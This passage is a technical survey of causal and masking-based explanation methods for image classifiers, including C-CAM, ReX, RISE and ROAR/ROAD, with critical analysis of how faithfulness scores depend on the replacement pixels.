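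C-CAM begins with ordinary heat maps from CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. For each organ, it averages the rough outlines over all the training pictures to get a map of where that organ usually appears. It uses this average in two ways:

- In the "category-causality chain", image content is the cause and the predicted category is the effect. The program compares a picture's rough outline with the average maps, combines those maps into one, and gives the result to the classifier as an extra input.
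- In the "anatomy-causality chain", anatomy is the cause and the shape of the outline is the effect. The program sets the heat map to zero wherever the average map for that organ is zero.

Chen and colleagues measured the results with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 100% means the computed outline matches the reference outline exactly.

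| Version | Prostate | Left ventricle of the heart | Four abdominal organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM | 69.45% | 72.01% | 52.17% |
| With anatomy chain | 71.88% | 73.80% | 70.47% |
| With both chains | 76.10% | 77.26% | 75.88% |
| With both chains and a final refinement | 77.26% | 80.34% | 78.15% |

Grad-CAM scored 46.09%, 69.81% and 42.88% on the same three tasks. The largest gain, 18 points in the abdomen, came from the anatomy chain. The chain helps there because the left kidney is always on the same side of the body, so erasing everything on the other side removes most of the confusion between the two kidneys.

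This use of anatomy is sensible for drawing outlines but can be harmful for explaining a classifier. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier may rely on tissue outside the prostate that happens to correlate with it. The anatomy chain removes such tissue from the heat map after the classifier has already used it, so the map would hide the shortcut and look more convincing. The category chain changes the classifier by giving it an extra input, but the Dice score measures only whether the map has the right shape and position, not whether the new classifier relies on the organ.

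### Causality-driven one-shot learning

In one-shot learning, a network must classify new pictures after seeing only one labelled example of each class. Carloni, Pachetti and Colantonio (2023), in *Causality-Driven One-Shot Learning for Prostate Cancer Grading from MRI*, tried to improve one-shot learning by using causal relations between features. They used 2,049 MRI pictures of prostate cancer from 382 patients. The training pictures came from Siemens scanners and the test pictures from Philips scanners, so the test also involved a change of equipment.

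Their idea derives from the work of Lopez-Paz and colleagues on causal signals in images. A bridge can appear without a car on it, but a car in mid-air cannot appear without the bridge, so the bridge counts as a cause of the car's presence. Carloni and colleagues look for similar asymmetries among the 512 activation maps in the last layer of a ResNet-18. For maps $F^i$ and $F^j$ they estimate a conditional probability, in one version of the method by

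$$P(F^i \mid F^j) = \frac{\mathrm{LM}_p(F^i \times F^j)}{\mathrm{LM}_p(F^j)}, \qquad \mathrm{LM}_p(x) = \frac{\sum_k x_k^{\,p}}{\sum_k x_k^{\,p-1}}$$

Here $F^i \times F^j$ lists every product of a cell in one map and a cell in the other, and $\mathrm{LM}_p$ is the Lehmer mean, a type of average with an adjustable parameter $p$. If $P(F^i \mid F^j)$ is greater than $P(F^j \mid F^i)$, feature $i$ counts as a cause of feature $j$. The network then gives more weight to features that cause many others.

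The formula does not do what it appears to do, though. The sum of all products of two lists equals the product of their sums, so the Lehmer mean of $F^i \times F^j$ is $\mathrm{LM}_p(F^i)$ times $\mathrm{LM}_p(F^j)$. The second factor cancels, which leaves

$$P(F^i \mid F^j) = \mathrm{LM}_p(F^i)$$

The other feature no longer appears in the formula. With $p = 1$, the Lehmer mean is the ordinary average, so "feature $i$ causes feature $j$" means only that map $i$ is more active on average than map $j$. The version of the method that uses the maximum of each map has the same problem, because its numerator is the same in both directions and the map with the larger total therefore always counts as the cause.

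A feature's weight is the number of features it "causes" minus the number that "cause" it, with negative values set to zero. Without ties, the most active of the 512 maps gets a weight of 511, the next 509, and the less active half get 0. The method therefore ranks features by their own activity. In the bridge example, the bridge would count as a cause of the car if its map were more active than the car's, whether or not the two ever appeared together.

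The ranking may still be useful. Carloni and colleagues measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Weights on the features | Low or high grade | Four grades | Lowest grade or the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.539 | 0.585 | 0.586 |
| Ranked | 0.550 | 0.611 | 0.712 |
| Ranked, then set to 0 or 1 | 0.556 | 0.614 | 0.713 |
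| Random | 0.535 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 0.540 | 0.571 | 0.612 |

The improvement is large in the last column, which uses the networks that had learned to separate four grades. The random weights show that it does not come merely from adding extra copies of the features. But random weights are the wrong control for a claim about causes, because they show only that ranking features by activity works better than ranking them at random. That would be unsurprising even if no feature caused any other.

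The comparison also gives the new method an advantage. For each task, Carloni and colleagues trained seven networks with each of two "causal" weighting schemes and used separate validation images to choose the best from each set. They trained only one network without the weights. Training the same network twice can give different results, so the best of seven would probably beat a single attempt even if the weights had no effect. This matters most in the first column, where the gain is less than 0.02.

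Carloni and colleagues use the word "causal" cautiously, placing their method on the first rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, which covers associations in observed data but not interventions. They are less cautious about their heat maps. In one example from each task, Grad-CAM highlights much of the left half of the image for the ordinary network, but mainly the prostate or the area around the lesion for the new ones. They call the smaller regions more reliable explanations. On the task of separating low from high grades, however, the best new network ranks a high-grade image above a low-grade one only 56% of the time.

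## Finding the pixels a decision depends on by searching over masks

CausalCAM and the feature weights of Carloni and colleagues are used to find causes in the activations that one complete image produces. A group centred on King's College London instead intervenes on the image by masking part of it. They run the classifier again and count a set of pixels as a cause only if the classification changes. They take their definition of "cause" from the study of actual causation, which concerns what brought about a particular outcome.

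### What counts as an actual cause

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it otherwise, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though it caused the bottle to break.

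The Halpern–Pearl definition, named after Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, repairs the test by holding some facts fixed as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. In general, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- the events and the outcome both happened;
- changing the events would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values;
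- no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

Suppose a candidate needs only one vote to win and two people vote for her. Changing either vote alone doesn't change the result, but changing both does, so the pair of votes is the cause and each vote is part of it. Likewise, in the spoonbill picture with two beaks, the actual cause of the classifier's answer is the pair of beaks.

### Pixels as switches

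*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to a causal model with only two levels. The first level has a switch for each pixel, where 1 shows the pixel and 0 replaces it with a fixed value. The second level is a single output, which is 1 if the classifier gives the masked picture the same class as the whole picture and 0 otherwise. Because no switch affects another, we don't need to hold other facts fixed, and the but-for test is enough as long as we apply it to sets of pixels.

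A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier predicts the same class when all other pixels are masked, and necessary if masking the set changes the predicted class. To count as an explanation, a set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it has the same property. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a set complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both.

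Chockler and colleagues prove that a minimal sufficient set is an actual cause when we start from a completely masked picture, where it explains why the masked picture does not get the class. A minimal necessary set is an actual cause when we start from the photograph. The necessary set shows more directly what the answer on this photograph depends on, although most of the published results concern sufficient sets.

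A classifier can also keep its answer while losing nearly all its confidence, meaning the probability it gives that answer. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60, but a tiny sufficient set gave the same answer with a confidence of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore require the set to produce at least $\delta$ times the original confidence, where $\delta$ is a chosen threshold. Adjustment pixels are the extra pixels needed to bring a complete set to exactly the original confidence.

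In the toy example with a fox as the third class, the beak alone keeps the answer "spoonbill", and masking it leaves a tie between spoonbill and flamingo. The classifier's confidence is 0.87 for the beak alone and 0.94 for the whole picture. If a tie counts as a change of answer, the beak is a complete set with $\delta = 0.9$, and the body consists of adjustment pixels. With $\delta = 1$, the complete set is the beak and the body together, and there are no adjustment pixels. So the user's choice of $\delta$ partly determines which group a pixel belongs to.

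### How ReX searches

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 switches, far too many to test every combination. Chockler and colleagues' program, ReX, works from large blocks down to small ones:

1. It splits the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. It masks every combination of rectangles and records which of the resulting pictures keep the original class. This takes 14 runs of the classifier, leaving out the whole picture and the blank one.
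3. It gives each rectangle a score, called its responsibility, for its part in the combinations that work.
4. It splits the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeats the tests. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while it refines the other, then swaps them.
5. It stops when a block has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four blocks have the same responsibility.
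6. It starts again from a new random split, 20 times by default, and averages the scores at each pixel.
7. It adds pixels to a blank picture, highest score first, until the original class returns. The visible pixels are the explanation.

Chockler and colleagues illustrate the repetition with a photograph of a person standing in front of the middle of a bus. The first split gives a crude map. Further repetitions bring out a peak on each side of the person, and after 100 repetitions the higher peak is around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone is enough for the classifier to answer "bus", while the front tyre is enough only when combined with a small piece of the rear one.

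The paper is inconsistent about how to compute responsibility. By its definition, a pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it. If the classifier needs both left-hand quarters of a picture, each quarter scores 1/2, as in the paper's example. But the printed procedure gives a block a score of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other blocks that must be masked before masking this one changes the answer. When both left-hand quarters are needed, masking either one changes the answer, so $k = 0$ and each scores 1. When either quarter alone is enough, each scores 1 by the definition and 1/2 by the procedure. The program's code is public, so a user can check which rule it follows. The final set is sufficient under both rules, because ReX tests it on the classifier, but its size and position depend on the scores.

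### Why exact answers are out of reach

Proving that a sufficient set is minimal may require ruling out every smaller part of it, while finding one smaller part that also works is enough to disprove it. For a set of 2,173 pixels, the number of smaller parts has 655 digits. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sufficient set is minimal is co-NP-complete, which means that no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Kelly and Chockler prove the same for necessary and complete sets.

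Checking that a set of pixels is minimal is hard because a classifier can go from the right answer to a wrong one when more of the image becomes visible. If that never happened, we could mask the set's pixels one at a time, and the set would be minimal if the answer changed each time.

ReX doesn't guarantee a minimal set, so the pixels it returns may include some that aren't needed. In exchange, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, and a picture takes about six seconds with ResNet50. ReX also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important blocks. This could fail when two pixels matter only in combination and each is surrounded by irrelevant ones. Chockler and colleagues report that they don't encounter such cases in practice and that their sets are very close to minimal. Both claims are hard to check because there are no exact answers for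 real photographs to compare against.

### A few per cent for the answer

Kelly and Chockler ran ReX on ResNet50, MobileNet and a Swin Transformer, using about 4,000 photographs from ImageNet as well as the PASCAL VOC and ECSSD datasets. They also applied ReX's final step, adding pixels until the network predicts the original class again, to the pixel rankings from Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME masks segments of the picture many times and fits a simple model to the network's outputs.

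| Ranking | Average sufficient set | Share of the picture needed to match the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 2,173 pixels (4%) | 53% |
| LIME | 7,037 pixels (14%) | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 2,561 pixels on ResNet50, 30,465 on Swin | 59% |

The averages for ReX and LIME cover all three networks, so the Grad-CAM figure for ResNet50 is not directly comparable with them. Grad-CAM identifies a small sufficient region on ResNet50 but does very badly on transformers. On Swin, about 61% of the picture must be restored in Grad-CAM's ranking order before the class returns. The results in the ReX paper were similar on ImageNet pictures with another transformer, ViT, where the average set covered 17% of the picture for ReX, 22% for LIME and 63% for Grad-CAM. On ResNet50 the figures were 3%, 6% and 5%.

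ReX has an advantage in this comparison because it builds its ranking from the same kind of masked picture that the final step uses. That is a good reason to use it to find small sufficient sets, but a method that finds larger sets may still be right about what the network relies on when it is given the whole photograph.

Much of the 53–59% in the last column may come from the program's stopping rule, so the apparent result, that the answer depends on a twentieth of the picture but the confidence depends on half, should be read with caution. The program adds pixels until the confidence equals the original to four decimal places. If one pixel carries the confidence past the target, the program continues until it happens to hit the target later. The stopping points also vary widely. For ReX, their standard deviation is about 14,250 pixels, or 28% of the picture. Stopping at a random point between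 a blank picture and a full one would give an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 29%. The similar results for three very different rankings also point to the stopping rule. A looser target, such as staying within 0.05 of the original confidence, would be more informative.

### The ladybug that became a newt

ResNet50 classified one photograph as a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46, and ReX found a small set of pixels that gave the same answer when only they were visible. When Kelly and Chockler made a few more pixels visible (10 according to the figure's caption, 20 according to the main text), the answer changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the answer was "ladybug" again.

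A classifier is monotonic if, once part of a picture is enough to produce the original answer, showing more of the picture never changes that answer. The ladybug example shows that ResNet50 is not monotonic, because adding certain pixels to the small set changes the answer, even though ResNet50 gives the original answer when those pixels appear in the complete photograph. A pixel's effect therefore depends on which others are visible, which matters for any attempt to sort pixels into causes and context. The set formula $G = C \cup B$ behind CausalCAM gives each feature a fixed membership, which these pixels don't have.

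In a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set of pixels must overlap every necessary set. Suppose a sufficient set $S$ and a necessary set $N$ shared no pixels. Masking $N$ would leave all of $S$ visible, so the answer would survive by monotonicity, but it would also have to change because $N$ is necessary, which is a contradiction. The argument fails for a non-monotonic network like ResNet50, where one set of pixels could produce the answer alone while the answer on the full photograph depends on entirely different pixels.

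Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of sufficient set, for which the classifier must give the same answer whichever other pixels are visible. The small ladybug set would fail this test. But their program does not really apply the test, because at each step it checks only two pictures, one with only the chosen pixels visible and one with only those pixels masked. It would therefore miss cases where a few additional pixels change the answer from ladybug to newt.

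It is less certain how far the newt example applies to ordinary photographs. A few hundred coloured dots on a blank background look nothing like the training pictures, so the classifier's answers may be much less stable there than on a photograph with one small part covered. A fairer test of stability would start from the full photograph and mask small random patches.

### What the remaining pixels reveal about context

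Kelly and Chockler's method groups an image's pixels by their effect on the classifier's output: pixels that are sufficient for the answer, further pixels that make the set necessary as well, adjustment pixels, and the rest. None of these groups is what Lopez-Paz and colleagues call "context", which they define by location. A sufficient set may lie on the background, and adjustment pixels may lie on the object.

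The 2021 definition requires the user to choose the contrast class, whereas Kelly and Chockler's method takes it from the classifier's output. After finding a complete set, they mask it and record the class of what remains. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, masking the complete set changed ResNet50's classification to "guenon", another monkey. They conclude that the network relied on the muzzle to tell the two apart. The muzzle is then a context feature under the 2021 definition for the question "Why colobus, rather than guenon?", and CausalCAM's set formula would remove it. But the muzzle is also a cause, because masking it changes the classification.

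In the same test, the classifier relabeled the ladybug photograph as a leaf beetle and the washbasin as a toilet seat. The new class was usually fairly close to the old one in ImageNet's category tree, though the two could be up to 24 steps apart. This suggests that the remaining pixels still indicate a general kind of object or scene, such as a monkey or a bathroom, and the complete set narrows it down. The outline of the masked area may also influence the new answer, as it did for the spider in its web.

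The results were much stranger for one photograph, which MobileNet misclassified as an ox with a confidence of 0.29. Masking the complete set changed the label to "moped" at 0.13, and the adjustment pixels alone were classified as "picket fence". Kelly and Chockler suspect that the original mistake caused these results. When the confidence is this low, the top class probably carries little information.

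Adjustment pixels come closest in this scheme to features that merely accompany a decision, since the class stays the same without them, but they do affect the confidence. In the main experiments they unexpectedly lowered it. Kelly and Chockler set $\delta$ to 1, so the complete set already produced at least the original confidence and the adjustment pixels had to reduce it. For the washbasin, they lowered it from 0.76 to 0.60, with 82% of the picture then visible. Shown alone, however, the adjustment pixels were classified as a washbasin. Since they are evidence for the answer in one setting and against it in another, calling them either "causal" or "contextual" would hide what they do.

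### More than one sufficient set

The picture with two beaks has two minimal sufficient sets, but other pictures can have far more. For example, a classifier might answer "green" if at least half the pixels are green. In an entirely green picture of four pixels, any two pixels are enough for that answer, so there are six minimal sufficient sets. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) uses this kind of example to show that the number can reach $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ for $n$ pixels.

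The program MultEX uses ReX's scores to look for several sets of pixels in one picture. It moves a circular window over the picture, masking everything outside it, until the visible part gets the right class, and then removes surplus pixels. For ResNet50 and 3,923 ImageNet pictures, it found only one set in 8% of the pictures and at least three non-overlapping sets in 74%. When each set had to reach 90% of the original confidence, the share of pictures with more than one set fell to 48%, so many of the extra sets produce the right class only with reduced confidence.

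Searching for several sets can reveal a possible shortcut that a single explanation would miss. In a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 classified as "racket", two of the sets that MultEX found included part of the racket. A third contained only part of the player's shorts, yet gave slightly higher confidence, 0.25 compared with about 0.23. The network has apparently learnt to associate tennis clothes with rackets. But although the shorts are sufficient for the answer, it may not depend on them when the racket is in view. Testing that would require masking the shorts and leaving the racket. Masking a complete set, unlike one that is only sufficient, must change the answer while the rest of the picture stays visible.

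Networks are also harder to compare because a picture can have several sufficient sets. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX on 15 networks of five types and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average sufficient set covered about 5% of the picture for EVA Giant, which has a billion parameters, and for the ConvNeXt network with the smallest sets, but around 25% for the older Inception networks. On pictures that the best network of each type classified correctly, these networks' sets overlapped little, with average Dice scores for pairs of networks ranging from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical sets.

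This could mean that the networks rely on different parts of the object. It could also mean that both can recognise the object from any of the same several parts, and ReX ranked a different one first for each network. For example, the ReX paper found four separate sufficient sets in one picture of a starfish. Two networks that could each recognise the starfish from any of the four could still have a Dice score of 0. Running ReX twice on the same network with different random splits would show how much disagreement to expect from the search alone.

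Kelly and colleagues also found that sets were larger when the network was wrong, by 2.6 percentage points on average. They suggest using an unusually large set as a warning sign, but acknowledge that such a small difference may have limited practical value. The best networks of all five types classified a picture labelled "grey fox" as "hyena", and none of their sets included the fox's black-tipped tail. A person would find that omission informative, but it doesn't prove that the networks made no use of the tail, only that they could classify the picture as "hyena" without it.

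### Objections to the masks

Nearly every picture that ReX tests is unlike anything in the training data. Kelly and colleagues accept this, but reply that the networks still classify such pictures sensibly and that the pixel sets it finds usually overlap the object as people outline it. The overlap is weak evidence. With ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC, 64% of the average ReX set lay inside the human outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM, but on ECSSD Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 67% to 62%. Agreement with a human outline also makes an explanation plausible rather than faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against judging faithfulness by human labels applies here too. If a network uses tennis shorts to recognise rackets, a faithful set may lie outside the racket.

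Kelly and colleagues also point out that the size of a set partly measures how well a network classifies masked images. An Inception network may need a quarter of the picture because it uses more evidence, or because blank areas disrupt its classification more. Trying other replacement values would help to distinguish these explanations. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow any function to supply the masked pixels, including one that takes them from another picture, but their experiments set all masked pixels to 0.

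Another objection is that pixels are not independent, since a cat's ear usually has an eye nearby. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening reply that covering the ear does not change the pixels of the eye. Pixels are correlated because of how the world produces pictures, but changing one in the file has no effect on the others. This reply is right for questions about the model, but it does not make the masked pictures any more realistic or justify conclusions about cats. Chockler and Halpern were more hesitant in 2024, when they wrote that there may well be causal connections between pixels and that no current method takes them into account.

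Kelly and Chockler don't promise that people will be able to understand the sets. A network can use any pattern that reduces its training loss, so a faithful set may look like scattered dots. The ReX set for one ladybug covers less than 1% of the picture. Such a set can show that a network needs very little of the picture to give its answer, but a person may still not know what feature those pixels represent.

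The method has more trouble with answers that report an absence. A diagnostic network with two classes must assign one of them even to a blank scan. If that class is "no tumour", the empty set of pixels is sufficient for every scan the network classifies as healthy, and the search returns nothing. Chockler and Halpern argue that the general definition can still handle such cases if one restricts the alternatives. A radiologist explains "no tumour" by pointing to the most suspicious places and saying why each is harmless, and an explanation could likewise consist of pixels from the most likely sites. It could also be a net of pixels spaced more closely than the width of the smallest possible tumour, whose values rule one out. But ReX ranks pixels, and when a tumour could be anywhere, no pixel obviously ranks above another. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*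 (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) therefore edits healthy-looking scans instead, using pixel values from ReX's explanations of positive scans.

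## Deletion and insertion tests, and why their scores can mislead

ReX masks pixels to build an explanation, whereas deletion and insertion tests mask them to grade an existing heat map, whatever method produced it. Researchers who claim a map is faithful usually cite scores from these tests. But the scores depend on what replaces the masked pixels, and a method that clearly beats guessing when one replacement value is used may do no better than guessing when another is used.

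### From a ranking to a score

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the two tests their usual form. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their score on the heat map.
2. Set the highest-ranked batch to zero, run the network on the result and record the probability of the original class.
3. Do the same with the next batch, and continue until the picture is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

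A low score is good, because removing important pixels should make the probability drop quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the sharp pixels, highest-ranked first, so a high score is good. If the recorded probabilities are $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{p_0}{2} + p_1 + \dots + p_{n-1} + \frac{p_n}{2}\Big)$$

We can illustrate the scores using the toy network with two classes, spoonbill and flamingo. We add two patches, sky and grass, that affect neither logit. For simplicity, both tests here use blank patches.

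| Order of patches | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, body, sky, grass | 0.98, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Body, beak, sky, grass | 0.98, 0.98, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Sky, grass, body, beak | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.56 |

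The first steps of the deletion curve test whether the top-ranked pixels are necessary, and the first steps of the insertion curve test whether they are sufficient. It is less clear what the later steps test, because by then most of the image has been deleted or restored.

Grad-CAM ranks the patches in the order of the first row, which gets the best possible score on both tests. But it scores the body half as high as the beak, even though the body has no effect on this network's answer. Neither test detects this error, because both use only the order of the pixels. Moving the body to last place would leave both scores unchanged. So even a perfect result cannot confirm that a map has separated the features that affect the network's answer from the ones that only accompany them.

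Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test without human judges. For insertion, they chose a blurred canvas because an oval region restored on plain grey can look like a balloon to a classifier, and blur makes such mistakes less severe. They rejected blur for deletion because they wanted the probability to fall as fast as possible, and a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. But black pixels can lower the probability both by removing evidence and by making the picture look strange.

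Their own method, also called RISE, covers the picture with thousands of random masks. Each mask begins as a 7 × 7 grid whose cells are visible with probability one half, enlarged with soft edges. A pixel's score is the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = E\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

where $I$ is the picture, $M$ the mask and $\lambda$ the pixel. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. It also did best on VGG16. Like ReX, RISE has an advantage here, because it learns its ranking from darkened pictures much like those in the deletion test.

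The test names are not standard either. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), "deletion" removes the least important pixels first, so a high score is good. The modified test on CT scans also kept the highlighted pixels. Readers need to check the order of removal before comparing scores from different papers.

### What replaces the missing pixels

A linear model shows why the replacement value matters so much. Suppose the score for "dog" is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the brightness of patch $i$, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Replacing patch $i$ with brightness $r$ lowers the score by

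$$w_i\,(x_i - r)$$

Suppose one patch shows a black dog, with brightness 0 and weight −2, so the score is higher when the patch is dark. The other shows bright snow, with brightness 1 and weight 1.

| Replacement | Drop from removing the dog | Drop from removing the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Black ($r=0$) | 0 | 1 |
| Grey ($r=0.5$) | 1 | 0.5 |
| White ($r=1$) | 2 | 0 |

The best-scoring map ranks the snow first when the replacement colour is black and the dog first when it is white or grey, even though the network is the same in all three rows. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation Through Robustness Analysis* that explanations tuned to black replacement favour bright pixels and often leave out dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog.

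In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for linear models. If the test replaces removed pixels with zeros, the methods with the best deletion score include occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients. If the test instead adds uniform noise to each removed pixel, only the pixel's weight matters, not its value, and by their proof the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

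The same instability appeared in a real network. When more than 15 explanation methods were tested on ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, the methods' deletion ranking changed with the choice of replacement. A researcher could therefore look for a replacement that favoured a particular method.

The insertion ranking was much steadier, but for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how far each partly restored picture lay from ordinary pictures in the network's features. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from ordinary ones, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from pictures that were still fairly normal. Insertion therefore rewards whatever makes the picture look familiar to the network fastest. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real picture. It adds that sharp maps tend to do well in deletion and spread-out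 maps in insertion, so a method can do well on one test and badly on the other merely because of the shape of its maps.

### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven heat-map methods on breast MRI. The dataset has 1,022 samples, each showing one breast, with 906 used for training and validation and 116 for testing. A transformer classified the scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant" with 57% accuracy.

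They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: black, white, or the lowest brightness in that scan. They set black and white at ten standard deviations below and above the mean, far outside the range of any test scan. The fourth, attention masking, works only for transformers. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes its answer by passing information between them. Attention masking blocks all information from the removed patch without putting anything in its place.

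| How patches disappear | Random order | Best method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

Lower deletion scores are better. When deleted regions are filled with black, the best method scores only slightly better than a random order, the confidence intervals overlap, and HiResCAM (0.358) scores slightly worse than random. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that none of the methods finds what the network uses. With attention masking, the same maps for the same network all score clearly better than random.

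The black scores probably carry little information about the maps. They are averages over the three classes, and a network that gave the same three probabilities for every picture would score exactly 1/3, because the probabilities add up to 1. Every black score is close to that, between 0.346 and 0.358. Apparently the first few black patches already ruin the prediction, and the order of the rest makes no difference.

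A large difference from random doesn't prove that a test is right, since an artefact could also favour some maps over others. The better argument for attention masking is that it adds no strange content to the scan. Masking still isn't neutral, because the network learned from complete scans and may react to missing patches in ways unrelated to the lesion.

Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, to compare them fairly with methods that ignore the class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's score then went from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Most of its success therefore came from the gradient of the particular class. (For GMAR, another of the seven methods, the paper prints two different scores under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445. Neither affects the top places.)

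Repeating the test with a second replacement is a reasonable precaution. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose mean colour in advance for its main test, then repeated the comparison with blur. Its method beat its main rival both times, though a third replacement could still reverse the result.

The problem is worse when the curves compare two networks instead of two explanations. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained one copy of a transformer to classify birds and another to write captions for them, then fine-tuned both as classifiers. They filled removed regions with the median colour. The caption-trained network lost more confidence when the highlighted regions disappeared, which they count in its favour. But it also lost slightly more when the *least* important regions disappeared. Greater sensitivity to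 patches of flat colour could by itself produce both results. Their other measures, which compare the maps with labelled parts of the birds, do favour the caption-trained network, but agreement with the labels shows only that its maps are plausible.

### Retraining, and more natural replacements

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the mean colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from their unfamiliar look.

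ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the top-ranked pixels from all training and test pictures, trains a new network from scratch, and counts a large drop in accuracy as a good result for the map. It was first checked on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. One ranking was deliberately wrong and removed the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy stayed level until the useful features began to be removed.

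In ROAR tests on real pictures, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than removing pixels at random. Only two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did much better than random.

But ROAR tests the new networks, not the one the map is supposed to explain. Suppose a network classifies Waterbirds images by the bird alone, and a perfect map highlights the bird. After ROAR removes every bird, a new network can learn to use the background instead and still correctly label 95% of images drawn from the training distribution. Accuracy hardly falls, so the perfect map scores poorly. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which features matter to one model. ROAR may also reward smoothness, since *Fine-Grained Neural Network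 Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) improved its own method's ROAR result just by smoothing the maps.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw. The shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a map covers a whole horse and the covered pixels are turned grey, the result is a grey horse shape that a new network can learn to recognise. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures.

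Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), is the score MetaCAM later used to choose its cut-off. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Direct neighbours count 1/6 each and diagonal neighbours 1/12. If the neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. With pixels filled in this way, a second network was much less able to tell which ones were original.

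Removing the most important pixels first should favour the same maps as removing the least important first, but the rank correlation between the two results was about 0 when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour. It rose to about 0.6 with ROAD's filling. With ROAD, rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so retraining was no longer needed, which cut computation by about 99%.

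ROAD also reversed part of ROAR's ranking. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four with a fixed colour and retraining. With the new filling it ranked first, and the variance version, one of the best methods in ROAR, ranked last. These results are from CIFAR-10, not ImageNet, but they suggest that much of the earlier ranking was due to the masks' shapes.

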